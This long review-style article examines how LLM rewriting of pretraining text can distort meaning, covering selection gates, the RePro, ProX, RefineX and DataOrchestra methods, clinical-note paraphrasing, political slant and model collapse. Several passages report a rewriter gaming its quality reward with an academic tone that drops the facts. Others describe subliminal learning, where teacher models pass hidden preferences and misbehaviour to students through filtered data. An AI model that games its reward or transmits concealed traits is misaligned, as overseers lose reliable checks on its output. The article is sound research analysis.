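A gate's score combines the rewrite's true fidelity with some error. The winner of a contest between many candidates is likely to be better than average, and also luckier than average. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this effect. Let s be the standard deviation of true quality among the candidates and e the standard deviation of the score's error. If both follow bell curves and the errors are independent, then on average

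winner's lead in score = κ × √(s² + e²)

share of that lead that is real = s² / (s² + e²)

Here κ depends on the number of candidates and is about 1.03 for four and 1.77 for 16. If s and e are both 0.1, the highest-scoring of 16 rewrites is about 0.25 above the average score, but only half of that gap comes from better fidelity. When fidelity varies less between rewrites than the gate's error does, most of the gap comes from the gate's error.

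Hu and Tang tested this by having Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for classification and maths tasks. They measured each version on a small set of questions, used to choose the best version, and then on new questions. With 16 questions in the selection set, the winner's real advantage was 1% to 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the setting. In their main study, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those 16 questions than on new ones. With 256 selection questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

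More questions could reduce this error because much of it was random. A gate's errors are often systematic, which is worse for a training corpus because the gate accepts the same kind of fault on page after page. For example, if a developer chose between rewrites of the policy sentence by their word overlap with the original, they would keep the version that changes "may" to "will" and discard the faithful paraphrase.

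Generating more candidates per page can make the gate more likely to select a rewrite with a flaw it misses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that whether selection finds a rare flaw depends on how common the flaw is and how many candidates there are. If 2% of rewrites contain a change that the gate mistakenly gives its highest score, then with one rewrite per page, 2% of pages get the flaw. With 16, the chance that at least one contains it is 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%, and the gate will usually select a flawed version if no other candidate scores as high.

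A better rewriter may not solve this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied models optimised against an imperfect score and compared that score with a stand-in for true quality. Larger models did better overall, but the gap between the two measures was about the same as for smaller ones.

Tan and colleagues' results show how hard it is to tell real improvement from a closer match to a judge's preferences. In their quality experiment, the model in training learned to favour the continuation that the judge ranked highest. Increasing the number of candidates from two to 16 raised its win rate against the starting model from 69.9% to 86.3%, but the same judge, with the same instructions, decided those comparisons. Scores on standard tests that don't depend on the judge rose only from 49.4 to 50.8, so the model did improve somewhat, but it is unclear how much of the gain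 in win rate reflects the judge's preferences.

A developer could have people compare a sample of the winning rewrites with their sources. *Whether or Where?* (2026) examines the closely related question of whether the highest-scoring candidates in a fixed pool are the most useful. Checking a random sample of all the rewrites would not answer that question, because the rewrites that the gate overrates most are concentrated among the winners. A second model judge would be cheaper than human review, but it would help only where its errors differ from the first judge's.

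## Can a rewriter be trained or restricted so that it changes less?

A gate can only sort rewrites that already exist, but developers can also train the rewriter to stay close to its source or limit the kinds of edit it can make.

### Training with rewards for fidelity

In RePro, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Yu and Xiong train a small rewriter by reinforcement learning, a method that makes a model's better-rewarded attempts more likely. They made one rewriter with four billion parameters and another with one billion. For each web page, the rewriter produces several versions, and each version earns a reward:

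r = 3 × [D(x′) − D(x)] + B + S + L

Here x is the source and x′ is the rewrite. D is an overall quality score out of 5 from DataMan, a language model that grades pretraining text. The other three terms reward fidelity, and each is either 1 or 0:

- B is 1 if the two texts have a BERTScore, which measures how closely their words match, of at least 0.65.
- S is 1 if a model judge finds the same formatting in both, such as a list or a block of code.
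- L is 1 if the rewrite is at most 1.25 times as long as the source.

With these weights, one point of quality counts as much as all three fidelity terms together. An exact copy earns 3, the same as a rewrite that gains a point of quality but fails every fidelity check. A rewrite that gains a point and passes every check earns 6.

The fidelity checks are fairly loose. Yu and Xiong set the threshold at 0.65 because about two-thirds of an untrained rewriter's outputs already reached it, not because people had judged texts above that score to mean the same thing. The length limit has no minimum, so it discourages padding but not omission. The formatting judge is told to ignore meaning.

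Training then compares each version with the others made from the same page:

advantage = (r − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Training makes versions with a positive advantage more likely. If every version passes the three checks, those points cancel out, and only differences in the quality score affect what the rewriter learns. None of the four terms measures certainty or opinion. For example, a rewrite of the policy sentence that changes "may" to "will" would almost certainly pass the checks, because it has the same length and formatting as the source and nearly the same words. If DataMan also rated it above a faithful paraphrase because it sounds crisper, training would push the rewriter toward "will".

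### What did the training achieve?

Yu and Xiong compared RePro with WRAP's Wikipedia-style paraphrases, with ReWire (the method from *Recycling the Web*, which uses a 70-billion-parameter rewriter) and with ProX, which makes small edits and leaves the rest of the page alone. For each method, they trained new models on equal amounts of high-scoring original and processed text. These are average scores on 22 tasks, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

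| Training text | 400M-parameter model | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.190 | 0.286 | 0.354 |
| With WRAP | 0.195 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
| With ProX | 0.196 | 0.290 | 0.357 |
| With ReWire | 0.201 | 0.290 | 0.356 |
| With RePro, 4B rewriter | 0.217 | 0.299 | 0.363 |
| With RePro, 1B rewriter | 0.217 | 0.297 | 0.367 |

RePro did best at every size, and its one-billion-parameter rewriter did about as well as its larger one. Rewriting 72 billion tokens took 1,728 GPU hours with the larger rewriter, including its training, compared with 63,360 with ReWire. Yu and Xiong put the smaller rewriter at about 87 times the speed of ReWire.

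The RePro paper also checked fidelity by sorting the key points of 30,000 sources by whether the rewrites supported, omitted or contradicted them. RePro's rewrites supported 95% of the key points and omitted or contradicted the other 5%. The share omitted was up to 92% lower than with WRAP and ReWire. This is a large improvement, but one key point in 20 is still a lot to lose or contradict across a whole corpus.

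Removing the three fidelity rewards lowered the 400-million-parameter model's score from 0.217 to 0.195, slightly below the 0.198 from prompting the same rewriter without training it. Fidelity therefore seems to make rewrites more useful as well as safer, although the comparison removes all three rewards at once, so the gain could come from keeping the length and formatting of web pages rather than their claims.

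### What happened to a page about Gallipoli?

In one of Yu and Xiong's examples, a web page lists five facts about Gallipoli, including the number of deaths from each Allied country. The rewriter trained without fidelity rewards expanded this into four paragraphs and dated the start of the operation to 19 May 1915, though the troops landed on 25 April. ReWire's version added the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand and Winston Churchill's resignation. Both of these versions and WRAP's also mentioned bravery and sacrifice, which the page does not.

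RePro's version leaves out the bravery and stays much closer to the list. It still changes the content slightly, although Yu and Xiong describe it as strictly adhering to the original. The prompt included an instruction not to add claims, but the rewrite says the Allies withdrew "despite initial advances", which the source doesn't mention. It also changes the deaths to "casualties", a word that normally includes the wounded.

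The rewriter behaved much worse when Yu and Xiong replaced DataMan with a quality classifier that judges pages by their short sequences of words. The rewriter soon learned to get high scores by adopting an academic tone. Its version of the Gallipoli page says that the text "provides a detailed account of the casualties" but gives none of the figures.

RePro's gate uses this same classifier to choose which originals and rewrites to keep. Because the reward uses DataMan, the rewriter isn't trained directly against its own gate, but the gate can still select for the wrong change. In another example, somebody on a job-interview website answers a programming question with a sentence beginning "i THINK". The rewrite explains the answer without any sign of doubt, and the page rises from the 5th percentile of the classifier's scores to the 98th.

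The answer happens to be correct, so training on this rewrite would not teach a model anything false. But the gate keeps only about the top tenth of the originals, so it would discard the hesitant version and almost certainly accept the confident one. If a rewriter did this regularly, the training data would contain the confident versions but not the doubts they replaced.

### Letting the model edit but not write

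Another approach is to have the model write editing instructions instead of the final text. *Programming Every Example* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ProX, in which a small model reads a page and writes a short program to edit it. The program can drop the page, delete a range of lines, replace one string of characters with another, or leave a passage unchanged. Ordinary software then runs the program, leaving the rest of the text exactly as it was.

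A large Llama model wrote the example programs that the small model learned from. The small model needs to output only a few words per passage, so processing 60 billion tokens takes only about 192 GPU hours. Training on the edited text raised average benchmark scores by more than 2% in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

ProX prevents accidental changes to lines the program leaves alone, but its replacement command can insert any string the model generates. The command is meant for cleaning up noisy text, but it could also replace "may" with "will".

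Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RefineX*, removed that option. They had found that large models over-edit even with explicit instructions and examples, by restructuring sentences, over-correcting spelling and imposing their own style. But they also found that free rewriting gave the biggest improvement in quality scores. They therefore used it as a guide to what needed deleting:

1. A 72-billion-parameter model freely rewrites a page.
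2. Software finds the smallest set of insertions, replacements and deletions that would turn the source into the rewrite.
3. It discards the insertions and replacements, and converts the deletions into a program.
4. A model with 0.6 billion parameters learns to write such programs for new pages.

The large model processed nearly five million pages, and further filtering left about two million training examples. When Bi and colleagues trained 750-million-parameter models on 20 billion tokens each, the models trained on RefineX's text had average scores 2.6% to 7.2% higher than those trained on text from the other methods they tested, including ProX.

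An editor that can only delete text cannot invent a date, add praise or change "may" to "will". A simple program can confirm that the editor only deleted text by checking that every remaining character came from the source in the same order, so developers don't need a model judge for this.

Deletion can still change meaning. Removing "critics say" from the policy sentence leaves "The policy may reduce theft in some towns, but it treats the poor unfairly", which turns a reported criticism into the author's own. RefineX can also delete part of a word if the string occurs only once on its line. The string "un" occurs once in the policy sentence, and deleting it makes the critics say that the policy treats the poor "fairly". Bi and colleagues filtered very short deletions out of the training examples, so their model is unlikely to write that command, but the software would run it.

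Each restriction rules out some errors and leaves some faults in place:

| What the editor may do | What it can repair | How it can still change the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Delete whole lines | menus, adverts, footers | by removing one side of an argument |
| Delete any string | also junk inside a line | also by removing a hedge, a "not" or "critics say" |
| Delete and replace strings | also misspelled or garbled words | also by changing "may" to "will" |
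| Rewrite freely | also broken tables and confusing prose | in any way |

Bi and colleagues accept that spelling errors will remain, arguing that they matter little in large-scale pretraining. That is plausible for an occasional typo, but deletion alone can't fix some pages. If a program has extracted a table from a web page as a column of scattered numbers, deleting characters won't restore the rows.

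### A different treatment for each passage

In *DataOrchestra*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to let the rewriter change each passage only as much as it needs. They split documents into passages of up to 1,024 tokens and use a 1.7-billion-parameter model to choose whether to drop, keep or clean each one. Cleaning can include deleting whole lines, rewriting to repair formatting and grammar, and adding explanations to technical text. For the last two, the model also writes instructions specific to the passage. It drops or keeps about 35% of passages without cleaning them.

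Huang and colleagues trained this model with the help of a much larger one, which proposed a treatment for each passage that the tools then carried out. A model judge checked each rewrite for lost content, false statements and remaining clutter. If a rewrite failed, the tool tried again with corrected instructions, up to five times. Huang and colleagues removed any rewriting step that kept failing or barely changed the passage. People who reviewed a sample of the verdicts agreed with over 83% of them.

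Leaving a passage unchanged is the only treatment that guarantees its meaning won't change. In one example, the model leaves alone a blogger's story about egg salad sandwiches, which Huang and colleagues consider correct because rewriting could distort the author's voice. But the questions used to plan the treatments cover clutter, broken formatting and technical content, not whether a passage expresses an opinion, so a political column with broken paragraphs would still go to the rewriter.

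Two of the printed failures show that neither deletion nor rewriting is reliably safe. In the first, a travel page alternates descriptions of French rivers and lakes with the words "ADD COMMENT", and the deletion tool removed every line. In the second, the rewriter was instructed only to make the spacing between sections clearer in a database entry for a human protein, but it also deleted the entire amino-acid sequence. Huang and colleagues point out that no later quality filter would detect this deletion, because the result reads more fluently than the original.

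### Why mix rewrites with originals?

Huang and colleagues also tested what happens when a model trains on rewrites alone. They processed the same web text with several methods, using a four-billion-parameter model as the rewriter for ReWire this time. These are percentage scores for new seven-billion-parameter models:

| Training text | Average of 11 tests | HellaSwag | MMLU (academic knowledge) |
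|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed pages | 44.8 | 52.6 | 29.7 |
| ProX | 45.7 | 55.7 | 30.6 |
| RePro rewrites only | 43.3 | 47.4 | 30.7 |
| ReWire rewrites only | 45.0 | 46.3 | 31.6 |
| DataOrchestra | 47.7 | 56.0 | 32.2 |

Training only on rewrites slightly improved academic knowledge but hurt language understanding. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most likely continuation of a passage, models trained on either set of rewrites scored at least five points lower than those trained on the unprocessed pages. Huang and colleagues suggest that rewriting removes some of the variety of web prose and breaks up reasoning that the original sentences connected. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the earlier finding by Niklaus and colleagues that reformatting text as tables lowered HellaSwag scores.

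RePro's low average doesn't contradict Yu and Xiong's results, because they trained on a mixture and used a classifier to select the best text. Huang and colleagues gave RePro neither advantage in this test, while their version of ProX could drop poor pages.

They then mixed 10 billion tokens of rewrites with 10 billion of originals and trained models with half a billion parameters. Adding randomly chosen originals made little difference, raising RePro's average from 37.8 to 38.1 and lowering ReWire's from 38.3 to 38.1. When a classifier chose the best-scoring rewrites and originals, both averages rose to 39.3. Much of the benefit may therefore come from selecting better text rather than from mixing. Training a model only on the selected originals would have helped separate the two effects.

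Mixing in original text mainly dilutes meaning drift. If the rewrites lean 0.03 toward one side of an issue and the originals don't lean at all, an equal mixture leans 0.015. But the originals that pass a quality filter are often different pages from the ones that needed rewriting, so they may not restore the particular doubts or criticisms that the rewriter removed.

### How much freedom should an editor have?

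The less an editor can change, the fewer faults it can repair, but greater freedom doesn't always produce better training text. Huang and colleagues added one treatment at a time to a fixed sequence that processed every passage the same way, again with half-billion-parameter models:

| Treatments applied | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 37.6 |
| Drop worthless passages | 38.9 |
| Also delete lines | 39.1 |
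| Also repair by rewriting | 38.2 |
| Also add explanations | 39.6 |

Most of the early gain came from dropping passages, which cannot alter the ones that remain. Rewriting meant to preserve the meaning lowered the score, and only the freest treatment, which adds material, raised it above the level reached by deletion. The full DataOrchestra system, which chooses treatments for each passage, scored 40.0, compared with 39.1 for dropping and deleting alone, but it used about eight times as much compute.

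Too much caution can also make a rewriter less useful. When Huang and colleagues used a larger, four-billion-parameter model to choose the treatments, the score fell from 40.0 to 39.4. After reading examples, they guessed that this model put too much emphasis on preserving the original, so the rewriter made only trivial edits. Chance could explain some of this small difference.

These scores don't measure whether a hedge or an accusation survived rewriting, so a developer can't use them alone to decide how much freedom to give the rewriter. For opinion pieces and carefully hedged findings, letting it only delete whole lines seems a sensible default, because rewriting could lose much of their meaning and benchmarks show little gain from it. To fix a scrambled table, a developer has to let the rewriter change more.

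A developer could adapt RefineX's comparison of source and rewrite to allow more repairs than deletion alone but fewer than free rewriting. Software could accept replacements that only correct spelling and reject any edit involving words such as "may", "some", "not" or "critics say". But a fixed list would miss many ways of softening a claim.

A developer who needs unrestricted rewriting could add rewards for preserving the source's certainty and opinions. Belem and colleagues found that asking the model to preserve certainty in the prompt helps somewhat. Yu and Xiong suggest using a checklist as a reward in future work, and Kaliutau's checklist for judges would be a natural starting point. But if the judge fails to detect some kinds of softened criticism, training could make them more common, so people would still need to check the highest-scoring rewrites.

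## Do changes made in rewriting reach the model trained on the rewrites?

Changes made in rewriting could affect the model trained on the rewrites in three ways. If a rewrite drops a fact or gets it wrong, the model may never learn the fact or may learn the error. If thousands of rewrites are slanted slightly in the same direction, the model may pick up that slant. And the rewriter's preference for some wordings over others could pass on one of the rewriter's traits, even if every rewrite means exactly what its source means.

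### What did the hospital notes lose?

In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) traced the loss of facts in rewriting through to models trained on the rewrites. They took 4.6 million notes from MIMIC, a collection of anonymised hospital records, and had three models with seven or eight billion parameters paraphrase them in "high-quality" clinical English. Each model rewrote the notes once whole and once in pieces of about 150 words.

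The team compared the wording of sources and rewrites, counted which medical concepts survived, and trained predictors on each version. They also had Gemini models split 25 notes and their rewrites into separate claims. Precision is the share of the rewrite's claims that the source supports, and recall is the share of the source's claims that the rewrite supports. These are the results for the five notes with more than 2,000 words:

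| Rewriter | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, whole notes | 0.904 | 0.309 |
| Llama, in pieces | 0.868 | 0.794 |
| Mistral, whole notes | 0.959 | 0.719 |
| Mistral, in pieces | 0.938 | 0.779 |

Llama lost about 70% of the claims when it rewrote long notes whole. Rewriting the notes in pieces kept far more claims but produced more unsupported ones, probably because the model filled in details without the rest of the note as context. Supplying the surrounding text, as Kimi K2's method does, might reduce the number of unsupported claims. However, the sample was only five notes, and no clinician checked Gemini's assessments.

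One of the researchers read some of the unsupported claims. In one, a likely infarction (tissue death from lack of blood) had become a confirmed one. In another, a test of how the patient's blood binds iron had become treatment with iron supplements. In a third, a blood pressure reading of 142 had become a breathing rate of 142 breaths a minute.

The predictors had four tasks: predicting whether a patient would die in hospital, whether a discharged patient would return within 30 days, which billing group the stay belonged to, and which of about 8,000 diagnosis codes applied. On the first three, predictors trained on rewrites did about as well as those trained on the originals. They did worse on diagnosis coding. The F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrong codes, fell from 0.564 with the original notes to 0.452 to 0.522 with notes rewritten whole, and 0.519 to 0.549 with notes rewritten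 in pieces.

Liu and colleagues then had the models rewrite their own rewrites, for five rounds in all, and trained new predictors after each round. Readmission scores stayed stable, but diagnosis coding got steadily worse, sometimes by a large margin. The decline in coding fits the gradual loss of facts seen when text is rewritten repeatedly and no model is trained on it.

The stable readmission scores are limited evidence, because even with the original notes the predictor scored only about 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, so the score could not fall much. Predicting deaths is a better test, because the score with the original notes was about 0.87. With the rewrites, it stayed between 0.86 and 0.88. The team also found no significant change in how fairly the death and readmission predictors treated patients of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups.

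The lower coding score shows that the rewritten notes had lost information, but not that the predictor had learned anything false. The team tested each predictor on notes rewritten in the same way as its training notes, and if a rewrite drops a condition, no predictor can find the code for it.

When Liu and colleagues added rewrites to the original training notes and tested on originals, the coding score rose slightly, from 0.564 to 0.570. For codes that appeared only ten times in the data, it rose from 0.036 to 0.104. Rewrites that lose detail can therefore still be useful alongside their sources, much as mixing in originals helped in pretraining. But all of these predictors only choose labels, while a language model trained on the same notes could also repeat the invented iron treatment.

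### Does slanted text produce a slanted model?

No published experiment seems to have trained one model on slanted or softened rewrites and another on the original texts, then compared the two models' opinions. However, several studies show that training on heavily slanted text can change a model's political opinions.

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), researchers further trained two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six partisan collections of text. The models' answers to a political questionnaire generally shifted toward the leaning of the collection they were trained on. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), the researcher fine-tuned one model on text from left-leaning publications such as The New Yorker and another on text from right-leaning publications such as National Review. Each model's training data also included answers that GPT-3.5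 had written with the same slant. On four political tests, each model shifted toward the slant of its training data.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied models that nobody had deliberately slanted. They found a strong correlation between the political stances in public training data and the models' behaviour, and in most of the models it was already present before fine-tuning. We would expect this correlation if the text caused the behaviour, but it doesn't prove that it did.

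The experiment closest to a test of rewriting uses articles from Wikipedia and Grokipedia. For *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) collected 52,304 articles with a version in both encyclopedias. They fine-tuned separate models on the two sets, then had them debate political statements with simulated users over five turns. Other models judged whether each reply accepted the user's argument.

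The researchers separated a user's politics from the position the user defended. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, while a right-wing user might oppose it as state overreach. Models without the extra training accepted left-leaning users' arguments more often than right-leaning users' arguments, even when both defended the same position. Fine-tuning on different political text could largely erase or reverse this preference.

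The two encyclopedias differ more in tone than in content, so the result makes it more plausible that a model can pick up a slant from the way a text treats its subject. But their facts differ too, and the experiment can't show which difference mattered. It also measured which arguments a model accepts, and those are not quite the same as the model's own opinions.

All of these studies used more heavily slanted text than most rewriting projects would produce. A collection of partisan magazines favors one side on nearly every page, while a rewriter might soften one accusation in fifty and leave the other pages unchanged. Nobody knows whether such a weak slant would affect a model slightly or not at all.

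### Can a faithful paraphrase pass on a preference?

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a preference through text that has nothing to do with it, an effect they named subliminal learning. The experiment, as Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set it out, goes as follows:

1. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, such as owls.
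2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
3. A program discards any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about the animal.
5. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

Students of the teacher that favoured owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. A teacher trained to behave badly in many situations also passed on some of that behaviour, even after Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with negative associations from the training data. They found the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not between independently initialised models.

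Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. As a model reads, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. An instruction to love cats shifts these activations in a fairly constant direction:

v = average of [h(instruction + x) − h(neutral instruction + x)]

Here x is a prompt, h gives the activations, and v is the shift, averaged over many prompts. The shift makes the model talk about cats and also affects unrelated choices, such as which random number comes next. Filtering removes the mentions of cats but not these side effects. A student built from the same model learns a similar shift as it learns to imitate the altered numbers, and so acquires the liking for cats too. The same numbers have no such connection to cats in a different model.

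When Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the learned shift in a trained student removed more than half of the effect, so the shift explains most of the effect but perhaps not all. They found the same mechanism when the teacher wrote code or paraphrases.

Gisler and colleagues ran the test that bears most directly on rewriting. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. After their strict gate had removed unfaithful versions, they fine-tuned a student from the same model on 10,000 of the paraphrases. A control student learned from paraphrases by GPT-4.1 nano without the instruction. For dolphins and eagles, they repeated the experiment with sentences hostile to the animal. The table shows how much more often the student named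 the animal as its favourite than the control student did, in percentage points:

| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Hostile sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 | 18.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| Owl | 3.6 (not significant) | not tested |
| Elephant | 2.6 | not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 | not tested |

Faithful paraphrases of insults to dolphins made the student more likely to choose dolphins. The few softened insults that passed the gate are unlikely to be the cause, because sentences about software and microscopes had almost the same effect. Frequent mentions of dolphins don't explain it either, since the control student trained on hostile sentences showed no significant increase.

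What the student acquired is less clear. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the teachers in these tests always love the animal, so a student might pick up a preoccupation with dolphins rather than a liking for them. Testing a teacher told to hate dolphins would help separate the two.

The set-up also differs greatly from ordinary rewriting. The teacher had instructions to think about its animal "all the time", and the student trained for ten passes on many versions of the same 1,000 sentences. The researchers tested only one model and did not test political or moral views.

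### Why couldn't a gate catch this?

A gate that compares a rewrite with its source can reject a change of meaning, but these paraphrases can pass on the preference without changing the meaning. The policy sentence has many faithful versions, including one that says the policy "might cut theft" and another that says it "could reduce theft". If a rewriter that prefers dolphins picks "might cut" slightly more often than an ordinary one would, each of its sentences is still correct, so even a perfect gate would accept them all.

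A model can pick up a preference from how often a rewriter makes each choice, and comparing one original with its rewrite won't reveal this. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) showed the effect with number lists in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In small Pythia models, students trained on the random lists acquired 40% to 92% as much of the teacher's preference as students trained on its real lists. In OLMo models the figure was 5% to 36%, so the order of the numbers, or their fit with the prompt, must have mattered more than in Pythia.

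A developer could test the rewriter instead of the rewrites. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced each text and checking that model for unwanted traits. Using several rewriters may also help. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced the effect to the 5% to 18% of tokens where teachers with different preferences would choose differently, and found that mixing data from several teachers mostly suppressed it.

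### Which rewriting methods are exposed?

Methods in which a model rewrites its own training answers, such as the one from Yang and colleagues, meet the condition that the rewriter and the student share a base model. But if the two are identical, the rewriter has no preferences that the student lacks. The risk arises when the rewriter was given instructions or extra training that the student was not, such as the political viewpoints that Tsirtsis and colleagues gave to Gemma.

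The effect should be weaker when a model is pretrained from scratch on another model's rewrites, because the two models don't share a base model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a test with a skill instead of a preference. A teacher that had learned to count letters answered ordinary instructions, and a student from the same base model was trained on the answers. In the stronger of two set-ups, the student's letter-counting score rose 32.5 points to 59.8%. A student from a different base model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

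Tang and colleagues found transfer between different models, though usually much less than between models that shared a base. Among Pythia students trained from the teacher's own base model, 97% ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, and the median increase was 35.3 percentage points. Among students that differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% exceeded every control student, and the median increase was 0.8 points. Most of these models had only 160 million parameters.

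Other teams have passed preferences between model families through ordinary prose. Gisler and colleagues say that the text in one of those studies still contained hints of the preference after filtering, so the effect is closer to training on a slanted corpus than to subliminal learning.

The fine-tuning method may also matter. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small add-on. The effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same standing instruction as in training, but in only 12.9% when given none. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer in three models when they trained all the weights, but Tang and colleagues did see it in a 160-million-parameter model. It is therefore unclear how far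 developers can rely on training all the weights to prevent transfer.

### Does the damage build up over generations?

In model collapse, where each new model trains on text from the last, errors accumulate and rarer content disappears. A simple case shows how. Suppose a model only has to learn an average, and its estimate from human data has a random error with variance σ². The next model trains on the same amount of text from the first model and nothing else, so it inherits that error and adds its own. After n generations,

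variance = nσ²

and it grows without limit. Now suppose that each generation trains on the original data and all the model-written batches so far. The newest batch is only 1/n of the total, so its error has only 1/n of the effect:

variance = σ² × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, no matter how many generations follow. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) argues that developers can avoid collapse this way without knowing which texts are real. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) also concludes that keeping the original data prevents collapse rather than just delaying it.

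*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) concludes, more pessimistically, that some harm persists in any mixture unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. This conflicts less than it seems to with the more hopeful analyses, because they study a different setup. *Strong Model Collapse* replaces real text with synthetic text in a training set of fixed size, and tests whether the model does worse than it would with real text alone. The more hopeful analyses examine whether errors grow forever when synthetic text is added to the real text. *Position* (2025) draws a similar distinction between replacing old data and accumulating it.

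*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) considers developers who collect new human text for each generation of models. They can avoid collapse by giving that text enough weight in training, but they have to know which text is human to set the weight.

The calculation with π²/6 also assumes that the errors are random. Suppose instead that each generation's text is shifted by an amount b from the model that wrote it, always in the same direction. Keeping all the old data then slows the drift but doesn't stop it. The average moves by b × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which is about 1.9b after ten generations and keeps growing slowly, compared with 9b after ten generations if new data replaces the old. As with chains of rewriting, going back to the human sources each time prevents this build-up, as long as the rewriter doesn't become more slanted.

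Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, looked for a growing bias about gender and jobs. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on 27,752 human-written biographies, then on its own versions, in which it kept the first 30 tokens of each biography and invented the rest. They repeated the rewriting and training for a total of five rounds, discarding the old versions each time. They tested how accurately the model identified the professions of men and women from biographies, and averaged the squared differences between its accuracy for men and for women.

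This gap rose from 13.2 after training on human text to 15.8 after the first round and 19.4 after the fifth. A separate measure of social bias doubled. The gap did not grow steadily in every set-up. When the model instead wrote biographies after seeing three human examples, the gap peaked at 18.8 in the second round and fell back to 13.5.

Proskurina and colleagues warn that bias can grow before the usual measures show a problem. The model's score on MMLU, an academic test, supports this warning because it barely changed after one round of training. By the fifth round, it had fallen from 42.1% to 32.1%. Perplexity improved throughout, but the team measured it on each round's training text, so the improvement shows only that the model's own writing had become easier to predict.

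Another proposed defence is to verify synthetic text before training on it, but this works only for faults that the verifier can detect. The model judges that Kaliutau tested approved many changes in certainty, so a corpus that passed such a check in every generation could still lose its hedges. No check on meaning would remove a preference carried by word choice, either.

Most rewriting carries less risk of collapse than these experiments did, because each rewrite starts from a human text. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) reports that a model trained on 32% rewritten text outperformed its rewriter on 10 of 16 sources of web text, with about a tenth of the training compute. The new model therefore isn't limited to the rewriter's level of ability, but this result doesn't show whether it acquires the rewriter's opinions.
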